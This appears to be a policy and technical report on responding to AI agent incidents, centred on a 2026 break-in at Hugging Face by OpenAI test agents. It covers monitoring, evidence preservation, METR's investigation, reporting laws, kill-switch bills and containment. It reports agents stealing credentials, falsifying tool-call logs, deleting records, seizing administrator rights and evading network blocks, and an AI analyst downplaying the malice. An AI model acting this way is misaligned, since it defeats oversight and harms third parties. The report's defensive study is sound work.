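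These rates are only illustrative. NIST (2026) reviewed the monitoring of AI systems in use and noted repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies, which could supply real rates.

The gain also depends on the recheck making different mistakes from the monitor. If both are language models reading the same transcript, a legitimate security exercise may look like an attack to both. If the recheck wrongly confirmed 30% of the monitor's false alerts instead of 1%, about 300 false alerts would remain, and only 3% of the remaining alerts would be true. A falsified transcript would also mislead both models.

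METR found a case of such shared bias. One of the agents under investigation had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, under a bland and misleading description. METR's AI analyst, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked another AI analyst to review the case, and it replied that the original account might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The agencies recommend verifying key facts with humans and cross-checking them with models from outside the originating family. Rechecking against a different record, such as the victim's access log, would help even more.

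The calculation also underestimates the defenders' chances by treating runs as unrelated. About 700 agents took part in the July attack. If a monitor had a 1% chance of flagging each agent, independently of the others, its chance of flagging at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or 99.9%. The true figure would be lower, because agents that share a method tend to escape the same monitor. Still, a developer that looks for connections between weak alerts can catch a group of agents that would each have gone unnoticed alone. Hugging Face's software detected the break-in by connecting several signals.

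### What to preserve first

When responders rebuild machines, delete accounts and end programs after a suspected incident, they destroy evidence. The agencies want developers to keep, as far as the investigation requires, the model's weights and checkpoints, the environments the agents ran in, the sandbox and network logs, and a record of any action or tool call that the system refused. It makes sense to start with the evidence that will disappear soonest.

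Responders usually need to preserve the running environment first, including its memory, temporary files, installed software and network settings. The agencies recommend single-use machines, which give an agent less chance to leave something behind for later. But automatically deleting these machines after each run also destroys the evidence, so responders need a way to suspend deletion immediately. Logs with short lifetimes come next, including those held by outside services, whose owners must receive a request before the logs expire. Weights and checkpoints are large but stable files, and the main danger to them is a routine that deletes old copies.

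Rejected tool calls are easy to overlook because they have no effect. On 9 July, one of the agents that had taken over its virtual machine tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then found another way out. A log of only successful connections would have omitted the blocked attempt, which was both a warning and good evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

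Checkpoints help investigators find out when a behaviour arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether it emerged suddenly. Researchers can hardly answer these questions if only the final model was saved. They also need somewhere safe to run the model under investigation. After the incident, OpenAI sensibly locked away the research model responsible for most of the attack, but this meant that METR couldn't question it.

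Waiting to copy evidence makes it less reliable, even when nobody deletes anything. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. By 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over a group of machines that ran the package server, so they could have edited the board before OpenAI copied it. METR thinks this is unlikely because it saw agents try to delete messages and never saw one succeed, but it had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

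### Logs an agent cannot rewrite

The best way to protect a log is to send each entry immediately to a separate system that the agent can't reach. In July, agents often edited or deleted the log files they could find, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI recorded those by another mechanism.

Developers can also make tampering with logs visible. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. If every log entry contains the hash of the previous one, an altered entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes, so the operator needs to regularly store the latest hash somewhere else, preferably with another organisation.

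This protects entries only after the system has written them. If an agent falsifies a tool call before it reaches the log, the log will preserve the false entry intact, so a developer also needs records from more than one layer of the system.

Every action also needs its own timestamp. METR's transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run, and OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to reconstruct the rest. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a clock command, and estimated the times in between. It tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, the worst was about nine hours off, and the test favoured stretches with many known times.

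Official guidance on the details is still limited. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI and may update its log-management handbook to cover events in a model's life cycle, data origins, and forensic evidence.

### Reading more than anyone can read

METR's investigation is the most detailed public example of how to use such records. Its investigators had six days on site. Most of the 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The copy of the message board had 1.2 million relevant entries, many of them pieces of larger files.

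The investigators first had to check whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI initially supplied about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. METR drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked for their authors in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could identify the author for only three of these. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. In its own larger test, OpenAI estimated the collection's coverage at roughly 30%. For METR's last visit, OpenAI selected 1,196 transcripts with a simple text search for the message board's location. When METR repeated its test on this larger collection, it found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable author of six more.

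METR discovered only on its last visit that agents had successfully falsified tool calls. If it had published its report after an earlier visit, the report would have omitted one of the most important facts about the evidence.

METR then used GPT-5.6 Sol to search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. For each relevant entry, the model explained what was happening and rated its importance from 1 to 5. AI analysts read the highest-rated entries and random samples, and wrote reports. The human investigators read selected passages and checked the claims where they could.

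The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls altogether. The analysts also produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand, and METR had no time to read much of what some searches produced. It lists other limits:

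- The collection covers a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, partly because some machines had reset and lost recent records.
- Agents also communicated in places that the copy of the board didn't include.
- GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and METR can't exclude the possibility that it lied.
- METR had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data.

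METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but no human team could have read this material in six days. The method is therefore worth using, as long as people check any important finding against the original record. METR's best-supported results are those it could check this way, such as the share of messages it traced. Its impressions of how well the agents coordinated are weaker because they depend more on the analysts' summaries.

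Investigators also need models that can analyze the evidence. Safeguards on commercial models often block malicious code, and according to Elastic, a security software company, they blocked Hugging Face's forensic material. Hugging Face used its own analysis agents instead. METR had the same problem until OpenAI turned off the relevant filters. OpenAI also raised METR's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A response team should arrange access without these filters and with higher processing limits in advance, since a victim without a cooperative AI developer may otherwise have no capable model to use.

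According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while narrower early inquiries could establish basic facts sooner. In a comment on METR's report on the forum LessWrong, one reader blamed OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. Better access would remove some of METR's limits, but it would not reduce the volume of material.

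### Why a rerun may differ

Running the agent again may not show investigators what happened. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and one different word early on can lead an agent to act differently. The agent's surroundings also change, as websites update their pages and companies fix the flaws the agent used. In July, each agent's behaviour also depended on messages from hundreds of others, so the same agent, alone with an empty message board, might do nothing remarkable.

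A rerun that doesn't reproduce an incident is weak evidence that the original event was a fluke. Investigators can learn more by restoring the saved environment, including the messages and tool results the agent received, and running the model many times from the same point. This gives them a frequency, such as 12 bad outcomes in 200 attempts. They can then change one condition and repeat the runs to see whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. Reruns can't show what happened during the incident itself, so investigators still need the original logs.

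### How long to keep the records

The argument for keeping logs for a long time is that outsiders can learn of incidents late. TechRadar's contributor says that companies typically keep access logs for 90 days, and compares this with three delays: OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, Anthropic's false police tip went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. Only Google's delay exceeded 90 days, so the danger is slightly less general than he suggests. But a victim notified on day 84 has only six days to find the right logs and stop their deletion.

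However, complete records of agents can contain a great deal of private information. An agent that handles e-mail leaves transcripts full of other people's correspondence, and a log of stolen credentials would help another thief who obtained it. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile preserving weights, reasoning and rejected tool calls with their privacy duties and existing deletion schedules before an incident occurs. It also recommends having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal protections. This could conflict with the agencies' request that developers share timelines and transcripts with victims, so companies need to decide in advance which records they will hand over.

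The conflict is milder in testing than in ordinary use. Test tasks contain little data about real people, so developers have little reason to delete those transcripts quickly, although they should restrict access to any credentials or outside data the agents collected. For agents that serve customers, a company could delete full transcripts after a few weeks unless an alert or outside report led it to keep them. It could keep a smaller record of times, agent identifiers, accounts and destinations for a year or so. An outsider who reported a problem after four months could then still learn which agent was responsible, though probably not why it acted.

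## Judging severity and deciding who may order action

When an alert persists after a recheck, whoever decides how to respond needs to estimate how likely it is to be real and how much damage would follow if it is. They need a rule for choosing an action based on those estimates. OpenAI's on-call staff had no such rule on 27 June, when they let the test continue. The person deciding also needs permission to act, or a way to reach someone who has it at any hour.

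Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) described this weakness a year earlier in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Their report for RAND, a nonprofit research institute, covers situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They found that developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, or when staff should pass a problem to people with more authority, and that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly. They also want disclosure channels and legal protection for employees who report dangers.

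These recommendations fit the events of 27 June well. An exercise in which agents took over a shared server would have been good preparation, and a protocol could have required the on-call staff to wake somebody more senior. The report's account of detection fits less well. It treats pre-release tests as a main source of early warning, and cautions that models may behave differently in them than in real use. In July the test itself caused the harm, so emergency thresholds have to apply during testing too.

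### When acting is worth the cost

A simple rule is to act when the probability that the alarm is real, multiplied by the harm that acting would prevent, exceeds the harm that acting would cause. The threshold probability is therefore the harm caused divided by the harm prevented.

Suppose an alarm suggests that a developer's agents are attacking other companies. A full shutdown would cost $20m and avert $2bn of damage. A partial restriction, such as cutting the agents off from the internet, would cost $1m and avert 80% of the damage, or $1.6bn.

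- Partial restriction instead of doing nothing: $1m ÷ $1.6bn ≈ 0.06%
- Full shutdown instead of partial restriction: an extra $19m ÷ an extra $400m = 4.75%

The developer should restrict the agents if there is at least a 0.1% chance that the alarm is real, and shut everything down if the chance is at least 5%. Without the option of partial restriction, full shutdown would be worthwhile above 1% ($20m ÷ $2bn). A cheap partial measure therefore lets a company act much earlier and makes it reasonable to wait for better evidence before shutting down completely.

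The figures are invented, but they suggest that OpenAI should have stopped the test on 27 June. ExploitGym had no customers, so a pause would mainly have delayed some research. Even a small chance of a break-in at another company would have justified the delay.

The rule leaves out several things, including whether a harm can be reversed. A developer can lift a restriction the next morning, but nobody can recall stolen weights once they have spread. This is a reason to restrict first and investigate afterwards, even when the probability is slightly below the threshold. Shutdowns can also do permanent harm, for example if a hospital depends on the model.

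Repeated false alarms can also make restriction less worthwhile, because staff may respond more slowly after several hundred of them. If each alarm has a 0.1% chance of being real, a restriction that averts 80% of the damage from a real incident prevents $1.6m of damage per alarm on average and costs $1m. If slower responses reduced the share averted to 50%, the restriction would only break even. With a monitor that raised about 1,000 alerts a day, like the one in the earlier example, developers could not afford a $1m restriction for every alert, so they also need measures cheap enough to use on a single suspicious agent.

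The size of the harm is usually unknown as well. Suppose a real attack has a 90% chance of doing $20m of damage and a 10% chance of doing $20bn. The average is still about $2bn, so the thresholds barely change. But a responder who considered only the most likely outcome, $20m, would not restrict the agents until the probability of a real attack reached 6.25%, about a hundred times the correct threshold.

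Finally, the developer may not count all the harm. If it expected to bear only a tenth of the damage because the rest would fall on other companies, going from restriction to full shutdown would cost an extra $19m and avert $40m of its own losses if the alarm was real. It would therefore wait until the alarm was 47.5% likely to be real, while everyone else would want it to shut down at 4.75%. This is the best economic argument for not leaving the decision to the developer alone.

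### Criteria for an international response

Some incidents are too large or too widespread for one company or country. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for recognising them, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and with what confidence?
2. Does a legal exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
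3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor considers them together.
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, and is that harm at least "severe", the fourth level of the scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
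7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near-miss reveal a fault that other systems or countries share?

The answers lead to one of three results: "escalate" (international coordination), "alert" (sharing information or offering help), or "discard". Any event on the third list leads straight to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed yet. Gomez and her co-authors took this idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see how far it spreads.

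They tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, including a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two led to an alert, and three were discarded. The method worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. It worked less well for harms that accumulate, such as the sexualised deepfakes that users of the chatbot Grok were making at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might score only 2 or 3 for severity, so the fourth criterion allows assessors to add them up.

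The test is useful but not very strong evidence. The assessors designed the criteria themselves and acknowledge that others might have judged the cases differently. They also report that neither the deepfakes nor a case of psychological harm from chatbots reached level 4 in any single category of harm, although both supposedly led to escalation because of their combined severity. The assessors discarded an alleged ricin plot in India because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The cause is often uncertain in the first hours of an emergency, so the first criterion should let through cases where AI is only a plausible cause.

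The two companies would have rated the July break-in differently. On 20 July OpenAI knew that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, which looks like a loss of developer control and so calls for immediate escalation. A week earlier, Hugging Face knew only that somebody's AI agents had copied some code and datasets. It couldn't tell whether a developer had lost control or a criminal was using the agents as intended, and the damage was well short of severe, so the incident would probably have reached an alert at most. Gomez and colleagues call this problem "detection asymmetry", in which developers usually see the danger first and have the least incentive to report it.

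"Loss of developer control" needs a definition that a tired engineer can apply. Even OpenAI could have argued on 27 June that it was still in control, since it could switch off the machines at any time. A reasonable definition would be that an agent has administrator rights that nobody gave it.

### Incidents that weaken a safety argument

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in a developer's "national security case", without using a scale of harm. The developer would write this case before releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. It would be a structured argument, made up of specific claims supported by evidence, that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. For example, a developer might claim that the model cannot help a technically skilled user with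 no security expertise to find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting.

The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate with extensive access to the model, and require all relevant developers to improve their security. Ortega based the proposal on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where operators must already report some events that harmed nobody.

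This definition covers near-misses and avoids arguments about severity during an emergency. But it depends on how the developer writes the case. A vague claim is hard to weaken, and a developer that promised little would have little to report. The definition also sets no minimum for "weakens", so a strict reading could flood the agency with trivial reports. The agency could address both problems if it had to approve the claims in advance.

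The regime would have covered only part of the July incident. Ortega limits it to publicly released models, and the only model behind the attack that was on sale was GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents. If Sol's case had included the claim that the model could not carry out a serious cyberattack, the break-in would have weakened that claim, and notice would have been due by 21 July. OpenAI announced its role that day anyway. Ortega mentions that the regime could also apply to internal tests. It would then have helped much more, because the takeover of the package server could have triggered a notice in June.

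### Reporting duties and deadlines

Most existing laws count an event as a serious incident only once it has caused harm. Gomez and colleagues mainly examined California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it has led to harm such as death or injury. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also requires harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. A developer may detect the theft but have no way to find out whether it hurt anyone.

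Reporting deadlines vary more than the triggers for reporting. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice for these developers sets the deadline for a first report by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

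OpenAI reported its role in the break-in a day after discovering it, so none of these deadlines would have made it report sooner. If the deadlines had run from the alert of 27 June, however, a report would have been due by 30 June in New York, 2 July under the EU's deadline for cybersecurity breaches and 12 July in California. The first two dates fall before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. But no outsider had visibly suffered harm by 27 June, so the alert would not have started any deadline under a law that requires reports only after harm.

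SB 53 has one trigger that does not require harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. The July agents might have met it by falsifying records of their own tool calls. However, the law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it and requires evidence of materially greater catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could have argued that the trigger did not apply.

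The numerical thresholds also differ widely. SB 53 defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers European finance, sets much lower thresholds for a major computer incident, such as 100,000 affected clients, a duration of more than 24 hours or costs above €100,000. A bank's staff can check most of these during the incident. Similar thresholds would suit AI developers too, as long as they came with triggers for dangerous events that have not yet done damage.

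Congress may override some state rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would, as introduced, bar states from creating new duties in several areas, including incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed a version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one.

A duty to report an incident doesn't give the recipient power to act on it. SB 53's reporting rule, for example, gives California's emergency office no authority to order a model shut down, even if the office receives a complete report within an hour. Slides from NIST's May workshop warn against assuming that "reporting mandates substitute for response capability". They also warn against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, but a regulator can avoid this by asking for a brief notice first and the analysis later.

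### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create such a power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. The bill covers an AI system if developing it took more than $100m of computing power at current cloud prices, the company offers it to others, and the company and its affiliates together earned at least $500m from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of CISA and would have to update these definitions every year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

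Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100m of damage
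- it conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could determine that such an incident had occurred and then order the company to take proportionate action. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and telemetry, warn users and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then check. Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, stresses that officials could not trigger the action themselves and would have no direct access to the company's servers.

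Graduated orders start with something mild, such as slowing the model down or disabling one capability, and move to suspension or shutdown if necessary. The sponsors' press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), lists the ability to throttle a system among the requirements, but the bill only directs the Secretary to consider requiring it. A company could therefore have a certified way to stop its model but no prepared way to slow it, even though partial measures are the ones worth using when the probability of a serious incident is low.

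A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. It could be fined $2m a day for ordinary violations and $20m a day for defying an order. A company earning more than $7.3bn a year from a model, or $20m a day, might find the fine cheaper than a long shutdown. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would probably be a stronger threat than the fine.

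The bill may well not have applied to the incident that prompted it. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the break-in began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The agents arguably left the test when they entered Hugging Face's systems, especially since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and the meaning of that phrase should be settled before an emergency. Congress could fix this by exempting tests only while their effects stay inside the test environment.

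The reporting deadline is a bigger problem. The Secretary can't order a response to an incident the department doesn't know about, and companies have 15 days to report one. The attack on Hugging Face lasted less than three days, so a company could comply with the law and still report a similar attack too late for the Secretary to use the emergency power.

### The Emergency Button bills and the British amendment

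John Kennedy, a Republican senator, wants a simpler law that leaves the decision with the company. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Tom Kean Jr introduced an Emergency Button bill in the House on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*.

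None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, although he hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January. His election to the fourth-highest post among House Democrats may help, because they will then control the House. But the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress about which ideas should go into a final law, and President Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for mandatory kill switches but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

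The British government rejected a kill-switch amendment that Lord Clement-Jones proposed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an officer of the software company ThoughtSpot, reports that the government argued that Britain could not simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. This argument holds for a model that runs abroad and attacks British targets, but it is less convincing for a model that British hospitals or banks are using, because cutting off their access would at least protect them from its mistakes.

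### The case for emergency powers, and the objections

Lieu's supporters argue that developers of powerful models currently have no legal duty to be able to switch them off, and that officials have to improvise. His office says that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. If officials are going to intervene anyway, it is better for them to use a law with a defined trigger and a right of appeal. The public seems to agree. The office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut models down. But few people would say they opposed an off switch, and the poll doesn't show how legislators should write the trigger.

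Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the law requires. He is probably right about speed. In an attack that lasts hours, the developer has to act by itself because a federal order would arrive too late. But some emergencies last longer. OpenAI needed until 29 July to find the last running copy of its research model, and a less cooperative company might have refused to look.

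The worry about a false baseline assumes that companies would otherwise do better. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, a software company, which found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Most of these organisations were not the giant developers that Lieu's bill covers, and Kiteworks sells security products, so the figure is weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, the finding makes it hard to believe that competition alone has produced working off switches.

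Several security specialists object that there is no single thing to switch off. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, a security company, told ITPro that AI runs in data centres, on laptops and on phones, and that responders would have to find all of it first. TechRadar's contributor would prefer that companies learn to cancel one agent's credentials without stopping anything else. The writer blames two other incidents of 2026 on poor configuration and monitoring, and thinks no emergency shutdown power would have prevented them. In one, Anthropic's models reached real systems from a misconfigured test. In the other, according to researchers, OpenAI agents uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a software registry. These are good reasons to doubt that a kill switch could stop every copy of a model, but they are weaker objections to Lieu's bill, which applies to models that a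 few large companies offer through their own services and includes suspending individual accounts. In the Hugging Face case, somebody with the power and the knowledge to stop OpenAI's test on 27 June might well have prevented the attack, but the government had neither.

A shutdown could also do a lot of damage. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, points out that businesses build their work around particular models and could face disruption overnight. Small companies are more likely to depend on a single model. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident. It would be sensible to require the same consideration before an emergency order, unless waiting would make matters worse.

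The civil-liberties objection is that emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, examines the powers of state governors, some of whom can already suspend laws and seize property during a "man-made" disaster. It cites the COVID-19 pandemic, after which Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. For AI, the commentary recommends an objective trigger, which might rest on the findings of a technical body independent of the company involved. It also recommends listing the powers officials may use and having declarations lapse unless the legislature approves them within a short period, such as 14 days. The commentary notes that a governor could still act in the first hours under these limits.

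Lieu's bill does poorly by these standards. Its trigger includes an AI system concealing its "intention". Experts could dispute for months whether this had happened, but the Secretary would decide without an independent finding. The list of possible orders is open-ended. The Secretary would have to report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and no expiry date for orders. Freedom-of-information laws would not cover nonpublic information that companies submit, which makes sense for security flaws but would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified. A company could challenge an order in court, but the bill does not specify whether the order would remain in force during the case. Having orders expire after 14 days unless a court or Congress renewed them would not slow the Secretary's initial response.

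## Stopping or limiting the system

Responders have to choose how much to shut down, from disabling one agent's password to switching off a whole data centre. A broader measure is more likely to stop whatever is causing the damage, but it also stops more harmless work. Responders therefore need several options ready before an incident.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) contains an early list of options for AI developers, written when most AI products were chatbots that customers reached through the developer's servers. The options fall into five groups: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down.

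Developers could combine these measures. In one hypothetical case, a company lets customers send many more requests per hour, and some of them use the extra capacity to run agents that steal trade secrets. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services and energy firms. It keeps the limit in place for several months while it identifies the culprits.

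Nearly all of these corrections act on the model or its customers. They would have been less useful in July 2026, when the agents were part of the developer's own test and there were no customers to block. OpenAI also had to act on credentials, machines and network connections.

### Ten measures, from narrow to broad

The speeds in this table are rough estimates for an organisation that has prepared the measure and has staff on duty.

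| Measure | Who can do it | Speed | What it breaks | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | The operator or outside service that issued them | Minutes, though open sessions may last longer | Other jobs that share the credential | Logins continue, perhaps from another account |
| End one agent's run | Whoever runs the harness or the machine | Seconds | The agent's unfinished task | The agent restarts, or programs it launched keep running |
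| Pause similar agents | An operator with a list of its agents | Minutes | Every task of that kind | An agent outside the group behaves the same way |
| Disable a capability | The developer, or the business that runs the harness | Minutes for a tool, weeks for retraining | Features that need the capability | Agents get the same result with another tool |
| Block users | The developer or a reseller | Minutes | Legitimate work by anyone in the blocked group | The same requests arrive from new accounts |
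| Return to an earlier model | The developer, or a customer if the old version is still on offer | Minutes to hours | Applications built for the newer model | The old model has the same fault |
| Withdraw the model | The developer | Minutes for a public service, days for internal copies | Every application that depends on it | Traffic from a forgotten copy |
| Suspend computing power | The compute provider, or a developer that owns its machines | Minutes to hours | Other work on the same machines | Activity resumes at another provider |
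| Isolate a network | The network's owner or provider | Minutes to hours | Every service on the network, perhaps including the responders' own access | Outsiders still see connections from it |
| Cut a data centre's power | The owner or the electricity company | Minutes, or longer with backup power | All customers' work, and any evidence in memory | Generators start, or the work moves elsewhere |

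The order is approximate. Isolating a network of ten test machines does less harm than withdrawing a model with millions of users, and it restricts every agent on those machines, whichever model the agent uses.

### Stopping one agent

Ending an agent's run doesn't cancel any keys the agent has copied or left for others, as OpenAI found on 19 July, when agents used keys from earlier runs. Responders therefore need to revoke every credential an agent could have read at about the same time as they stop the agent. The agents had read 956 stored secrets that day, and the safe course would be to replace them all, because responders can't tell from a log of which secrets were used whether the agents copied the rest.

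Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already set in motion. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a payment instruction that an agent has sent to another system. The payment may still go through after the agent stops, so somebody has to check whether it is pending or complete. Otherwise, a business could see a dashboard that shows no activity and conclude that the problem is over. The piece also describes August 2026 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations that stopping the agent's own processes may not be enough. Emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and cut the connection between the agent and the machines running its model.

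Several companies now sell tools that work from outside the agent's software. This matters because an agent that has taken over its machine, as two did in July, may be able to disable an off switch on that machine.

JetStream Security's product stops a single agent by revoking its permissions. According to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026), the company first maps which permissions each agent holds and which employee is responsible for it. The operator can reverse the shutdown, and the software records who ordered it. CrowdStrike's tool stops an agent where it is running, prevents it from relaunching and cuts off its access to the company network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Nvidia launched a product called Sentry on 28 September 2026, which IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill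 switch' is complicated* describes as hardware-level protection that quarantines agents when they exceed their limits. Hardware is a better place for such a control than the agent's operating system, which an agent with administrator rights can change.

The descriptions of these products come mainly from their sellers, so they explain what the tools are meant to do but not how well they work against an agent that resists. A map of permissions also covers only those the company granted, so it would not list the Hugging Face tokens that OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, a competing security company, told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time".

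A company that can't buy a special product can still prepare. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, another security company, advises technical staff to list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent workload its own identity. They can then revoke one identity's access with their cloud service's existing controls. The list also lets them pause all agents that share a model, a task or a suspicious set of instructions, which is hard to do without a list if an incident happens in the middle of the night.

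### Limiting or withdrawing a model

Disabling one capability can be enough when the fault is narrow. In February 2024, Google temporarily stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people after discovering a problem with the content (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*), but the rest of Gemini stayed available.

Developers can remove a model's tools more easily than its knowledge. They can disconnect a model from the web in minutes, but changing what it has learned requires more training and then tests to check that the change worked.

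O'Brien and colleagues point out that training a model with human feedback steers it away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them. A filter that blocks dangerous output is a quicker temporary measure.

Blocking users works when only a few of them are causing the problem. If the culprits are unknown, a developer can limit misuse with an allowlist, which cuts off everyone except customers approved in advance. O'Brien and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases in which this fails. In one, the developer expects attackers to break into approved accounts, so it withdraws the model completely. In the other, the allowlist does little because the model itself is at fault, and about 15% of the approved customers' requests keep going wrong after everyone else has lost access.

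Returning to an earlier model has a similar weakness, because the earlier model may have the same fault. In the second case, the developer refuses to restore any earlier model until it has tested that model for the same behaviour.

Fully withdrawing early chatbots caused fairly little disruption. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either. Withdrawing a widely used model now would break many more applications. The developer also has to find internal copies of the model, which took OpenAI until 29 July.

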